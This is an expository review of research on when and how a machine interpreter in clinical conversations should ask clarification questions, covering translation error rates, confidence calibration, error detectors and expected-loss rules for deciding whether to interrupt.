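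Dialogue systems have traditionally asked speakers to repeat or rephrase the whole utterance, because a programmer can write one request and use it everywhere. To ask a targeted question, a system must first work out which words it got wrong. *Towards Natural Clarification Questions in Dialogue Systems* (Stoyanchev, Liu and Hirschberg, 2014) gives rules for the next step, turning a sentence with a known gap into a question. The default rule repeats everything before the gap and adds "what?" Other rules cover cases where this sounds wrong. For example, if the missing word describes a noun, as in "these ___ plans", the program asks "Which plans?"

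Stoyanchev and colleagues had people rate the program's questions about 84 sentences alongside questions written by other people. The raters found the program's questions less natural than the human ones but about equally meaningful. The short "which" questions did best, scoring 4.3 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.6 for questions from the default rule. The researchers suggest that a good question is as short as possible while still making clear what it refers to.

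Raters were less enthusiastic about targeted questions than one might expect. They scored whether they would rather hear each question than a request to repeat the whole sentence, and the average was 3.4 out of 5 for the program's questions and 3.3 for the human ones. Only the "which" questions reached 4.0, and there were just 15 of them. The raters were also reading sentences on a screen, so they never had to repeat anything. The rule that works for plans would also have to change for doses, because no doctor would expect to be asked "Which milligrams?"

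### When the question rests on a wrong guess

A targeted question can confuse people if the system is wrong about where the problem lies. In *Detecting Inappropriate Clarification Requests in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Liu, Sloan and colleagues (2014) studied how speakers respond when this happens. Seventeen Americans read sentences aloud to a simulated system and answered questions the researchers had prepared. The questions used every form in the table except the open one, and some combined a gap with a request to rephrase. After "We hope this won't create a furor", the system asked "Create a what?", which makes sense if it missed only the last word. The researchers deliberately made nearly two-thirds of the questions unsuitable.

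Some speakers corrected the system. After one read a sentence about having to "dole out punishment", the system treated those words as a name and asked for the spelling. The speaker replied that it was a phrase, not a name, and repeated it. Others ignored the mistake. When the system misheard "hyperbaric chamber", it asked "Put you in a high what?" and asked for another word for "perbaric". The speaker just said "Hyperbaric chamber."

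A person would find that second reply helpful, but a simple program could mishandle it. If the program pasted the answer into the gap it had asked about, it would get "put you in a high hyperbaric chamber". A machine interpreter therefore has to reinterpret the original sentence using the answer. It must also accept an answer it did not offer. If it asks "One-five or five-zero?" and the doctor says "sixteen", it has to use sixteen instead.

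Liu and colleagues also trained a program to tell from the reply whether the question had been unsuitable. It was right 88.5 percent of the time, compared with 63.2 percent for labeling every question unsuitable. About half its errors involved questions with a gap. The researchers think this is because speakers often ignored a bad question and supplied the right words, so their replies looked normal. The program worked from transcripts, without the tone of voice that might have revealed confusion. Even so, the result suggests a useful safeguard, since a machine that detects that its question was unsuitable can then ask for the whole sentence.

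### When people carry on without asking

People often carry on without asking about a missing word. In *Clarification Questions with Feedback* (Stoyanchev, Liu and Hirschberg, 2012), online workers read 475 sentences from acted conversations between English and Arabic speakers. In each sentence, a blank replaced one word that a speech recognizer had got wrong. Three workers per sentence said whether they would carry on or stop to ask. They chose to carry on in 60 percent of cases. In 30 percent they wrote a targeted question, in 7 percent a general one such as "Please repeat", and in 3 percent a request for confirmation.

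Whether the workers carried on depended heavily on the kind of word they thought was missing. They carried on 86 percent of the time if they took it for a question word such as "where", but only 27 percent of the time if they took it for a noun. Their caution with nouns was sensible, because they usually recognized that a noun was missing but guessed the actual word only 10 percent of the time. For example, nothing in "do you own a ___" shows that the missing word is "hardhat". Stoyanchev and colleagues did not report on numbers separately, but a missing dose poses the same problem, since "Give him ___ milligrams" shows that a number is missing but not which one. The 60 percent figure is a weak guide for interpreters, since the workers had no patient waiting and did not have to say the missing word to anyone.

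People ask even less about what a phrase refers to. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, examined 100 typed dialogues from a building task in Minecraft. An "architect" who could see the target structure told a "builder" where to put colored blocks. The builders hardly ever asked about phrases that experts had marked as having more than one possible referent, such as "the red end" of a row with two red ends. They assumed one meaning, acted on it, and often checked afterward with "like that?" They did ask when an instruction left out necessary details, such as a block's color or which way a row should run.

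The researchers then gave language models the same dialogues up to the same points. The models asked more about ambiguous references than the human builders had, and less about missing details of the task. The human builders had queried none of the 16 ambiguous references to objects in the game. The best model asked a relevant question about five of them, and the weakest about none. In one dialogue, the architect mentioned "the previous one". The human builder picked the wrong block and had to redo the work, whereas a model asked which of two places the architect meant.

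This does not show that models are naturally more careful than people, because Madge and colleagues had told the models playing the builder to include a question if an instruction might be unclear, and had given them a slot in the answer for it. The models were also small or old by late 2026 standards, and the study did not measure whether their questions would have improved the building.

The builders' habit of acting first worked because the architect could watch the blocks go up and object at once, and the builder could then take them down. An interpreter can't check its guess by asking "like that?", because a doctor who knows no Spanish couldn't answer. To act first and check afterward, the interpreter would have to tell the doctor in English what it had just told the mother.

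People ask far more when everything is unfamiliar. In *How Should Agents Ask Questions For Situated Learning?* (Gervits, Roque and colleagues, 2021), 22 people steered a robot around a virtual spacecraft and put away tools with made-up names, and they could consult a human "commander" by text. Of their 1,122 messages, 760 contained questions. Among those the commander directed step by step, people who asked more about where things were did worse at the task. One likely reason is that the commander often did not know. A machine interpreter also needs to ask the right person, since the mother cannot tell it what the doctor said.

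### What a third person changes

Most of this research concerns people who share a language. But *Some Thoughts on Repair in Interpreter-mediated Asylum Interviews* (Wadensjö, 2025) analyzes repair in real interviews at Sweden's migration authority, where a case officer types up the applicant's story as the interpreter relays it.

In one interview, a man from Kazakhstan explained in Russian that the authorities accused him of stirring up hatred between the Uighurs and the Chinese. Partway through the Swedish version, the interpreter lost the last word. She switched to Russian and asked "between the Uighurs and?", a typical repair question that leaves a gap for the missing word. He answered "and the Chinese, these", and she finished her sentence in Swedish. But he was still talking, specifying that he meant the Chinese living in Xinjiang. She missed this while checking with him that she had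 the phrase right, so the official record didn't mention Xinjiang.

In a conversation in one language, the person who asked would normally have closed this exchange with an "oh, OK". Here the next words were in Swedish, which the man did not understand, so he could not tell whether his answer had got through. A machine can avoid part of this problem by continuing to listen while it speaks, and by translating whatever the speaker adds. It can also confirm the answer in the speaker's language before it addresses the other person.

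Another of Wadensjö's examples concerns who is responsible for a repair. A case officer asked the interpreter to repeat the end of a Ukrainian man's answer. The interpreter asked the man to say it again, but after a brief silence she suggested her own version. He said "yes", and she gave that version to the officer in Swedish. The officer could not know whose wording it was. He then asked what the abbreviation "ATO" meant. Without involving the applicant, the interpreter told him it meant "anti-terror operation", but he wrote down "anti-terror organization". The repair failed even though her answer was correct, because nobody checked what he had written.

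While the interpreter questions one person, the other is left out, which is why the professional codes require interpreters to announce what they are doing. In a third interview, an interpreter working by phone told the applicant in English to wait, explained to the officer in Swedish that he needed to ask for shorter sentences, and only then made the request in English. Telling the applicant to wait matters because a speaker who hears the interpreter address someone else may mistake this for the translation and keep talking.

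Listeners can also ask for repair, but only after the interpreter has spoken, and they need a reason to ask. *Help me to help you to help me* (Lee and Hong, 2020) examines about 160 minutes of South Korean police interviews with a Russian-speaking murder suspect. She often asked for repair, mainly because the interpreter's command of the languages was weak. She would have had less reason to ask if the interpreter's mistakes had sounded fluent.

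Sometimes the other person settles a doubt without being asked. If the machine has to guess whether a cousin is male (*primo*) or female (*prima*), the mother's reply will probably reveal which is right, and the machine can use the right word from then on with no harm done. She might also ask the doctor to repeat the dose so she can write it down, which would give the machine a second chance to hear it. But if the machine has already guessed the dose aloud, it shouldn't count on her asking, because she may leave with the wrong number.

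### Wording for the fifteen/fifty case

None of these studies tested a question about a misheard dose, but together they suggest how to ask one. The machine should let the doctor finish, then wait briefly in case the doctor repeats the number. If the doctor doesn't, it should say "One moment, please" in English, then tell the mother in Spanish, "This is the interpreter. I didn't hear the amount clearly, so I'm asking the doctor."

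The machine could ask the doctor, "Interpreter's question: how many milligrams, one-five or five-zero?" Including "how many milligrams" lets the doctor give a number other than those two. When the doctor says "one-five", the machine repeats "One-five, thank you", so the doctor can object if it has misheard again. Then it gives the mother the complete instruction in Spanish, including anything the doctor added while answering.

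## Can a machine interpreter tell when it is wrong?

A machine interpreter can detect some of its own mistakes, but every method researchers have tried misses many errors and raises false alarms about translations that were good enough. How much these failures matter depends partly on how often the machine makes mistakes.

### How often machines get clinical speech wrong

For *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026) took 14 passages of doctors' speech, averaging 79 words, from recordings of real appointments. A researcher read each one into an iPhone, and Google Translate's voice mode translated it into Amharic, Arabic, Burmese, Spanish, Swahili and Vietnamese. Trained interpreters translated the original recordings into the same languages. Professional translators who had not seen the original English then translated every version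 back into English. An experienced clinician, who did not know which versions came from the app, judged whether the mistakes mattered medically.

Google Translate got 28 of 84 translations clinically wrong (33.3 percent), while the interpreters got 4 of 84 wrong (4.8 percent). One error that the clinician counted as significant turned "every morning even if you don't have a headache" into "if you don't have a headache every morning". The app's error rate varied by language, from 2 of 14 passages each in Spanish and Vietnamese to 8 of 14 in Burmese.

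These rates are rough. The test used only 14 passages, the translation back into English may have added errors, and three of the interpreters' four clinical errors came from the Amharic interpreter. Even a long passage counted as wrong if it contained one serious mistake, so the app's error rate of a third does not mean it got a third of its words wrong. But the app had an easier task than it would in a clinic, because someone read to it clearly.

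*Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favorable result. Researchers at the University of Texas Health Science Center at Houston compared LingualAI, the center's own translation app, with two certified interpreters. Native English and Spanish speakers recorded three scripted ear, nose and throat appointments, 33 lines in all. Nine bilingual clinicians then rated the translations from 1 to 5 without being told which were the machine's. The researchers decided in advance to count LingualAI as no worse than the interpreters on a given quality if they could be statistically confident that it trailed by less than 0.3 points.

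LingualAI passed on medical terminology (0.07 points behind), meaning (0.13) and completeness (0.14). It failed on the other nine qualities, including clarity (0.50), fluency (1.13) and the clinicians' confidence in using the translation with patients (0.61). The study covered one language pair and one specialty, with no background noise or interruptions, and the raters often disagreed. A rare but dangerous mistake may also barely change an average rating. If one line in 33 scored 1 instead of 5 because the dose was wrong, the average would fall by only about 0.12 points.

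Results for one product are a poor guide to how another will perform. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, Chao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight medical interpreters rate translations of 40 exchanges from heart and lung clinics in Taiwan. ChatGPT, running the 2024 model GPT-4o, had a median accuracy of 5 out of 5, while Google Translate had 2. The researchers typed in transcripts, so neither system could mishear, and they left out exchanges that all the tools translated identically. Even so, the gap suggests that the best systems of late 2026 make far fewer mistakes than Google Translate did in Feinberg and colleagues' test.

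None of the three studies measured whether a system could tell which of its translations were wrong.

### Four signals of doubt

A machine interpreter's most direct signal that it may be wrong comes from its speech recognizer. The recognizer builds a transcript out of words and pieces of words, and at each step it scores every piece in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Suppose "fifteen" scores 2.0, "fifty" scores 1.6, and nothing else comes close. Since *e*^2.0 is about 7.4 and *e*^1.6 is about 5.0, "fifteen" gets 7.4 / 12.4, or about 60 percent. For a word made of several pieces, *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (Jia and Van hamme, 2026) averages the pieces' probabilities.

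Jia and Van hamme describe these probabilities as typically too high. Some are too low, because a recognizer looks for the best sentence as a whole, and that sentence may include a piece that ranked only second at its own step. Such a piece can't have a probability above 50 percent, even if it is right. More seriously, words the recognizer leaves out get no score. If it drops "not" from "do not take this with food", every remaining word may look certain.

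Another signal is quality estimation, in which a separate model compares the source with the translation and predicts how good the translation is, without a correct version for reference. Developers usually train this model on translations that people have rated. It can catch a word that was transcribed correctly but mistranslated. But many quality estimators use a transcript instead of the audio, so they can't detect a dose that the speech recognizer got wrong.

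Estimators that use the original audio could avoid this problem. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026), in *HydraQE*, built one and tested it on English speech translated into German and Chinese. It scored 96 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with people about which translation systems were better overall. Agreement was much weaker on single segments, roughly a sentence each, with a Kendall correlation of 0.29. Leaving ties aside, this means that HydraQE and the human raters put about 65 of every 100 pairs of translations in the same order, where chance would give 50. An estimator like this could help a hospital choose between two products, but it would be a poor guide to whether the interpreter should ask about the last sentence.

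An estimator with access to the audio may not use it. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (Züfle, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether estimators use information that only the voice carries. When a woman says "I'm tired" in English, for example, the Spanish should be *cansada*, not *cansado*. Two existing estimators that take in speech performed at or below chance when choosing the translation that matched the speaker's gender. They also failed when emphasis or intonation determined the meaning. Züfle and colleagues then trained new estimators, which tended to ignore the speech and score the translation mainly on its own.

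A machine can also translate the same sentence several times, with some randomness, and check whether the results agree. If "discharge" comes out six times as *alta* (a patient's release) and four times as *secreción* (fluid from a wound), the meaning is in doubt. If all ten versions agree, the translation is probably safer, although a model may mistranslate an idiom the same way every time. Each version also has to start from the audio, because if "fifty" is an error in the transcript, all ten translations of that transcript will contain *cincuenta*.

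Finally, a developer can ask a language model how good a translation is. In *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors*, Macháček, Züfle and Klejch (2026) asked Qwen2.5-Omni, a small 2025 model that accepts audio, to score translations from 0 to 1, and compared its scores with human ratings, again using Kendall's measure. The correlation was 0.41 for English into Hebrew and 0.33 for English into German, but only 0.02, or practically none, for English into Czech. Only one person rated each language, so some of the variation may come from the raters. Still, a developer could not assume that a score of 0.9 from this model means the same thing in two languages.

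### Finding the doubtful words

A score for a whole sentence doesn't show which words the interpreter should ask about, so Macháček and colleagues also tested whether models could mark the errors within a translation. Volunteers marked the errors in 32 minutes of translated speech from a debate and a conference talk. The researchers then compared the volunteers' marks with those made by Qwen and XCOMET, a quality estimator that reads only text.

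On average across the languages, Qwen marked about half of the text that the volunteers considered wrong, but only about 17 percent of what it marked was wrong. XCOMET was about as precise and caught slightly less. A machine interpreter that asked about everything Qwen marked would mostly ask about words that were fine. Some of its other questions would be about harmless grammar slips, because the volunteers marked those too.

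People are not perfectly consistent at this task either. When two of the volunteers repeated their work a month later, their new marks scored 72 out of 100 against their old ones for Czech and 56 for German. The score combines how many errors were caught with how many marks were right. XCOMET scored 39 and 31 on the same scale, about half as high. Larger models might do better than the two in this test, but they can't be expected to score 100 when the annotators don't.

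### What calibration means

Calibration is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. If a recognizer gives 100 words a confidence of 60 percent and 60 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 45 are right, it is overconfident. In the emergency room, the machine puts the chance that the doctor said "fifty" at 40 percent, and that estimate is reliable only if the machine is well calibrated.

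Researchers usually sum up calibration in two figures. Suppose a recognizer transcribes 1,000 words. For 900 of them, its average confidence is 98 percent and it gets 97 percent right, a gap of 1 point. For the other 100, its average confidence is 70 percent but it gets 50 percent right, a gap of 20 points. The expected calibration error is the average gap weighted by the number of words, which is (900 × 1 + 100 × 20) / 1,000 = 2.9 points. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap, 20 points.

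The average error is small because most words are easy. But the machine's confidence is far off on the 100 doubtful words, where it has to decide whether to ask. Jia and Van hamme emphasize the maximum error for this reason. They trained a very small additional model to predict whether each word was right, using the recognizer's scores and rankings. On audiobook recordings, this cut the average error for words from 1.67 to 0.35 points and the maximum from 17.9 to 8.2.

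Audiobook readers are calm and speak clearly, but calibration can change with the speaker's state. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) reports that recognizers' confidence varies with emotion and with the length of what someone says. A confidence threshold that works for a doctor giving routine instructions may therefore not suit a frightened mother. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that training language models on human feedback, a standard way of making them more helpful, may also make their probabilities less well calibrated.

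An interpreter also needs confidence scores that differ between right and wrong words, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. A recognizer that gets 94 percent of words right and assigns every word a confidence of 94 percent is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help identify which words to check.

### What was said and what was meant

Most of these signals detect only certain kinds of mistake. Word probabilities can reveal uncertainty about which words were said, but not about what the speaker meant by them, as with "comfort measures only". The table matches problems to the signals likely to detect them, given the information each signal is based on.

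| Problem | What might reveal it | What would probably miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise turns "fifteen" into "fifty". | Word probabilities, if "fifteen" was a close second | Quality estimation from the transcript |
| The recognizer drops the word "not". | Quality estimation from the audio | Word probabilities |
| "Discharge" gets the wrong Spanish word. | Quality estimation, or disagreement among translations | Word probabilities |
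| "Comfort measures only" could mean several treatments. | A language model told to look for missing details | Word probabilities and quality estimation, because a literal translation is faithful |
| The doctor says "fifty" but means "fifteen". | A model that knows the usual dose for a child | Any signal that only compares the translation with the speech |

Both hearing and translation need checking. In Macháček and colleagues' recordings, about half of the marked errors corresponded to mistakes in the transcript, and the rest arose in translation. XCOMET was somewhat better at finding the translation errors, while Qwen, when it had the audio, was somewhat better at finding the mishearings. Using both would therefore catch more errors than using either alone, but could also produce more false alarms.

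Asking for a repetition doesn't always fix a mishearing, because some words sound identical. Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, designed a detector to predict, as someone speaks, which words would be transcribed differently if repeated more clearly. They trained it on recordings of meetings and dinner parties made with both distant and close microphones, running the same recognizer on both versions. They treated words as worth repeating when the clearer recording changed the transcript, but not when the recognizer made the same mistake both times.

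This avoids some pointless requests, but it also trains the detector not to flag errors that need another kind of question, such as asking the doctor to spell a new drug's name. A machine interpreter would need a second detector for those errors.

### Why so many alarms are false

Even a detector that rarely flags a correct word can produce many false alarms, because it checks so many of them. *Error-Tolerant Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Kumar, Hewavitharana and colleagues, 2015) describes an older example, an English–Iraqi Arabic translator built at the American research company Raytheon BBN Technologies. The system looked for recognition errors before translating and could ask the speaker about them.

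BBN's detector used five clues to spot misrecognized words: the recognizer's confidence in the word, how predictable the word was in context, whether it appeared in a shortened list of alternatives, how many other words competed for its place, and whether the recognizer often got that word wrong. In a trial with pairs of English and Arabic speakers, the recognizer got 5.7 percent of English words wrong. The detector, set to flag about 1 percent of correct English words, caught 30.4 percent of those errors. For Iraqi Arabic, the recognizer got 6.8 percent of words wrong, and the detector, set to flag about 2 percent of correct words, caught 24.0 percent of the errors.

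These percentages give the following approximate results for every 10,000 words.

| | English | Iraqi Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong words | 570 | 680 |
| Wrong words flagged | 173 | 163 |
| Wrong words missed | 397 | 517 |
| Correct words flagged | 94 | 186 |
| Share of flagged words that are wrong | 65% | 47% |

In English, about a third of the flagged words were right, and 70 percent of the errors passed without a flag. In Iraqi Arabic, more than half of the flagged words were right. In one English false alarm, the system correctly recognized the word "yeah" but asked whether it was a name, and the speaker had to say "go ahead" before it would translate the sentence.

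The false-alarm rates of 1 and 2 percent come from recordings the researchers used to tune the system before the trial. Kumar and colleagues did not report the rates for the trial itself. If the English rate in the trial had been 2 percent, only 48 percent of the flagged words would have been wrong. The calculation also treats the recognizer's error rate as the share of words that were wrong, although that rate includes words the recognizer left out.

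Better speech recognition makes this problem worse unless the detector also improves. Suppose a recognizer gets only 1 percent of words wrong, and the detector still catches 30.4 percent of errors and flags 1 percent of correct words. In 10,000 words, it would flag about 30 wrong words and 99 correct ones, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would mark actual errors. Users would then have more reason to ignore the warnings.

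The same arithmetic affects how to read newer results. Parashar and colleagues set their detector so that 70 percent of the word pieces it flagged were wrong. At that setting, it caught 33 percent of errors in one set of meeting recordings, while a simple measure of how evenly the recognizer spread its probability over alternatives caught only 4 percent. In two sets of dinner-party recordings, the detector caught 49 and 10 percent. It clearly outperformed raw probabilities in most of the recordings, but the recordings were difficult, with between 16 and 25 percent of the word pieces wrong to begin with.

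A detector's flags are more likely to be right when errors are that common. In the meeting recordings where the detector caught 33 percent of errors, it must have flagged about 4 percent of the correct word pieces. If it performed the same way on speech with BBN's English error rate of 5.7 percent, only about 34 percent of its flags would be right. The detector isn't necessarily worse than the 2015 one, since BBN's speakers talked into close microphones and their errors may have been easier to find. But a developer can't expect the 70 percent figure from a noisy dinner party to hold in a quiet clinic.

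### When good scores go with bad conversations

The tests so far compare alarms with errors in words. An interpreter also needs to detect whether a translation achieves its purpose in the conversation. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) compares four automatic quality scores with a checklist of what each line of dialogue should convey, including content, intention and level of politeness.

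One study compared quality scores with a checklist for 5,624 translations by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Depending on the score, 10.3 to 12.2 percent of the translations ranked in the top quarter met no more than 60 percent of the checklist, while 62.0 to 69.6 percent of those in the bottom quarter met at least 90 percent of it.

If a machine interpreter asked a question about every translation in the bottom quarter of one of these scores, it would ask 1,406 questions, and about 870 to 980 of them would be about translations that worked well. It would also miss roughly 145 to 170 failures in the top quarter. A stricter trigger, such as the lowest 2 percent of scores, would lead to far fewer questions, but the published figures don't show how many of those would be justified. It would still miss the failures with high scores.

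These numbers may not apply directly to an emergency room, because the dialogue came from film and television subtitles and the systems worked with text. Only about 3 of the 16 items on a typical checklist concerned literal content, so many failures were matters of tone. In one example, Google Translate's Korean translation of an Indonesian line was too cold for the situation. The translation met only 2 of 23 criteria but had a high quality score. A human interpreter would want to avoid that mistake, but it isn't worth interrupting a doctor to ask about it.

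Gemini also judged its own translations against the checklist. Haznitrama and Oh found no sign that it favored them, but native speakers agreed with its verdicts only about 75 percent of the time. Three of the four quality scores also came from Gemini, so using different models can't explain why those scores disagreed with the checklist results. Gemini's answers differed depending on whether it was looking for translation errors or checking whether the line achieved what it should.

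Haznitrama and Oh also found that the scores tracked the checklist less closely for better translation systems. Quality scores detect garbled output well, and weaker systems produce more of it. Strong systems mostly make fluent, plausible mistakes. A developer who tests a trigger on an old system may therefore overestimate how well it will work on a new one.

### Using quality estimation as a gate

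A noisy score can still be useful if acting on it takes little effort. Farooq and Kanojia (2026), in *Quality-Aware Self-Correcting Speech Translation on an Edge Device*, used such a score in a translator that runs offline on a small computer costing less than 150 dollars. After each translation, a language model scores how similar the source and the translation are in meaning. If the score is below a threshold, the system generates several alternatives and chooses among them.

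The best way to choose among the alternatives was to pick the one that most resembled the others. On 1,012 written English sentences translated into Spanish, this improved the results slightly but reliably, while picking the alternative with the highest quality score did not. Farooq and Kanojia conclude that quality estimation works for deciding which sentences to retry but works poorly for ranking similar translations. However, they compared their system with one that made no corrections, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from retrying the right sentences.

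At the highest threshold setting, the system changed as many as 580 of the 1,012 sentences, so the gate must have flagged more than half of them. That is acceptable when the next step is a silent second attempt, which takes only computing time, but an interpreter that questioned the doctor that often would be useless. A machine could instead use the gate in stages. A low score would trigger a silent second attempt or a closer check of the audio, and the machine would ask a question only if doubt remained.

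A second attempt can't recover a number that the microphone never picked up. It also won't help if the machine starts again from the same wrong transcript. Farooq and Kanojia observed a similar problem with a method that forced the new translation to keep important words from the old one. The method made the results worse, probably because it preserved the mistakes that had triggered the correction.

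Singh and colleagues propose a gate for LingualAI that would bring in a human interpreter when confidence is low, a term is ambiguous or the conversation is especially important. They did not test it, so it is unclear how many calls it would hand over or how many serious errors it would catch.

### Differences between languages

A detector that works in one language may fail in another. XCOMET's score for marking errors was 39 out of 100 for English into Czech but only 2 for English into Hebrew, where it marked almost nothing. Macháček and colleagues suspect that its training data included too little Hebrew. A machine interpreter using XCOMET would ask hardly any questions about Hebrew translations, even bad ones. Qwen scored 18 for Hebrew, still low but far better, so developers may need different detectors for different languages.

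A machine interpreter would need a different threshold for each language direction. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026) describes a system that filters collections of translated text using a separate quality estimator and cutoff for each direction. An interpreter could do the same, so that a given score leads it to ask for clarification in one language but not in another. Separate thresholds can even out the number of alarms across languages, but they can't help a detector catch errors that don't affect its scores.

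Setting these thresholds requires translations that people have checked, which are scarcest for languages with few speakers online. Machine translation also tends to make the most errors in those languages. In Feinberg and colleagues' study, Google Translate got 43 percent of passages clinically wrong in Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili, compared with 14 percent in Spanish and Vietnamese. A hospital that tested its machine's alarms only in Spanish would know very little about how they work for Burmese speakers, who are more likely to need them.

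## When is an interruption worth its cost?

A machine interpreter that is 95 percent confident it has a dose right must still decide whether a 5 percent chance of error justifies interrupting the doctor. Engineers have studied a simpler version of this decision since the 1950s. For example, a machine that reads handwritten numbers on checks can leave the hard-to-read ones for a clerk. This is called selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains.

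### Abstaining to avoid errors

The classic rule for when to abstain is Chow's rule (Chow, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, 1970), which compares the expected loss from answering with the loss from abstaining. Suppose a machine reads checks, and a correct reading costs nothing, a misreading costs 10 dollars, and passing the check to a clerk costs 1 dollar. The expected cost of answering is 10 dollars times the chance of an error, so the machine should abstain whenever that chance is above 10 percent. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general version, in which some mistakes can be worse than others. The system abstains when the expected loss from answering is at least as large as the loss from abstaining.

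*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies what a system gives up by abstaining. It measures coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and risk, which in the simplest case is the share of those answers that are wrong. The recognizer from the calibration example got 97 percent of 900 easy words right and 50 percent of 100 doubtful ones. If it answers every time, its coverage is 100 percent and its risk is 7.7 percent. If it abstains on the doubtful words, its coverage falls to 90 percent and its risk to 3 percent.

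El-Yaniv and Wiener imagine a designer who wants an error rate of at most 2 percent and as much coverage as possible. The recognizer could reach 2 percent only by also abstaining on the riskier easy words, which its confidence scores would have to identify. Stricter targets can reduce coverage drastically. For one common family of classifiers, they prove that a system that must never be wrong may, in the worst case, have to abstain every time. Their proof assumes noise-free data, which an emergency room does not provide. A hospital that insisted on an interpreter with no errors might get one that asked about every sentence.

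El-Yaniv and Wiener calculate risk only over the cases the system answers, so an abstention never counts as an error. But an interpreter that abstains by staying silent leaves the mother without a dose, which may be as harmful as a wrong one. Unlike the check reader, an interpreter can also ask the person who gave the number. Asking takes time, but it may provide information the machine did not have.

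### A simple rule for asking

A basic rule needs only four quantities: the chance *p* that the rendering contains an error that matters, the loss *L* if it does, the chance *r* that asking fixes the error, and the cost *c* of the interruption. *L* and *c* must be in the same units.

If the machine carries on, its expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, it pays *c* whatever happens, and any error survives with probability 1 − *r*. The expected loss from asking is therefore *c* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*. Asking is better when

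*c* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* < *p* × *L*,

which simplifies to

*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*.

The table applies the rule to a dose and a remark about the weather. In its figures, which are all illustrative, a wrong dose is 100 times as bad as an interruption, and a garbled remark about the weather is 1.5 times as bad.

| | Dose | Small talk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error that matters (*p*) | 0.05 | 0.30 |
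| Loss from the error (*L*) | 200 | 3 |
| Chance that asking fixes it (*r*) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cost of the interruption (*c*) | 2 | 2 |
| Expected benefit of asking (*p* × *L* × *r*) | 8 | 0.72 |
| Decision | Ask | Carry on |
| Ask if *p* is above *c* / (*L* × *r*) | 0.0125 | 0.83 |

The machine should ask about the dose even though it is six times as likely to be wrong about the weather. As the last row shows, it should ask about the dose if it estimates just over a 1 percent chance that it is wrong, but about the weather only if that chance is at least 83 percent.

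No fixed confidence threshold gives the right decision in both cases. If the machine asks whenever the chance of error exceeds a threshold, that threshold must be below 5 percent for it to ask about the dose. But it would then also ask about the weather, losing 2 to save 0.72. A threshold of at least 30 percent would prevent the question about the weather, but the machine would then not ask about the dose either, losing 6 on average. The original emergency-room case is much clearer because, with a 40 percent chance that the dose is wrong, asking saves 64 on average. An interruption would have to be more than 30 times as harmful before the machine should guess.

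By the same rule, a question in the dose example is worth asking only if it has more than a 20 percent chance of fixing the error. A targeted question is more likely than "Please repeat that" to exceed that threshold.

All of this depends on *p* being reliable, which is doubtful for current systems. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. High stakes make the problem worse, because the machine has to distinguish a 1 percent chance of error from a 2 percent chance. A developer who doubts the machine's estimates could have it confirm every dose.

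### Choosing among several actions

Comparing expected losses also works for more than two actions. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applies this approach to LookOut, a scheduling assistant that Microsoft Research built in the late 1990s. LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could do nothing, ask whether the user wanted help, or fill in an appointment without asking.

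Horvitz gives each action one value if the user wants help and another if the user does not. An unwanted appointment window is more annoying than an unwanted question, but if the user wants an appointment, a question only delays it. The best action therefore depends on how likely the user is to want help. LookOut used two probability thresholds: it did nothing below the lower one, asked between them, and acted above the upper one.

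An interpreter can have two thresholds as well. Suppose it can also hand the conversation to a human, that doing so adds an illustrative loss of 30, and that the human fixes 98 percent of errors. With the other figures for the dose unchanged, the expected losses are as follows.

| Chance that the dose is wrong | Speak the likeliest version | Ask the doctor | Hand over to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
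| 1% | 2 | 2.4 | 30 |
| 5% | 10 | 4 | 30.2 |
| 40% | 80 | 18 | 31.6 |
| 90% | 180 | 38 | 33.6 |

Speaking is best below 1.25 percent, asking is best from there to about 78 percent, and handing over is best above that. For small talk, handing over is never worthwhile, because the total loss from a mistake is only 3.

In Horvitz's account, the thresholds for acting depend on the situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is absorbed in another task, so the system should be surer before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, and the system should act sooner. An interpreter's thresholds should also depend on the situation, since a question disrupts little while the doctor is looking up a chart and a good deal more while the doctor is explaining a diagnosis.

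*Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2013; first presented in 2000) extends the method to spoken dialogue. Its system, Quartet, estimates the probability of a failure at each of four levels: whether the person is attending to the system, which words the person said, what the person wants, and whether the person and the system are engaged in the same activity. It then picks the response with the highest expected value.

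The levels matter because a system can get words wrong and still identify what the person wants. A visitor told Quartet's virtual receptionist, "I'm here to visit Fred Smith. Can you contact him?" The recognizer turned the second sentence into "way you contact in", but the receptionist still identified this as a visit and correctly offered to call Fred Smith. An interpreter has less freedom because it has to translate the second sentence into Spanish, but it too can let a recognition error pass if the meaning is clear. So *p* in the rule is the chance of an error that matters, which is usually smaller than the chance of any error.

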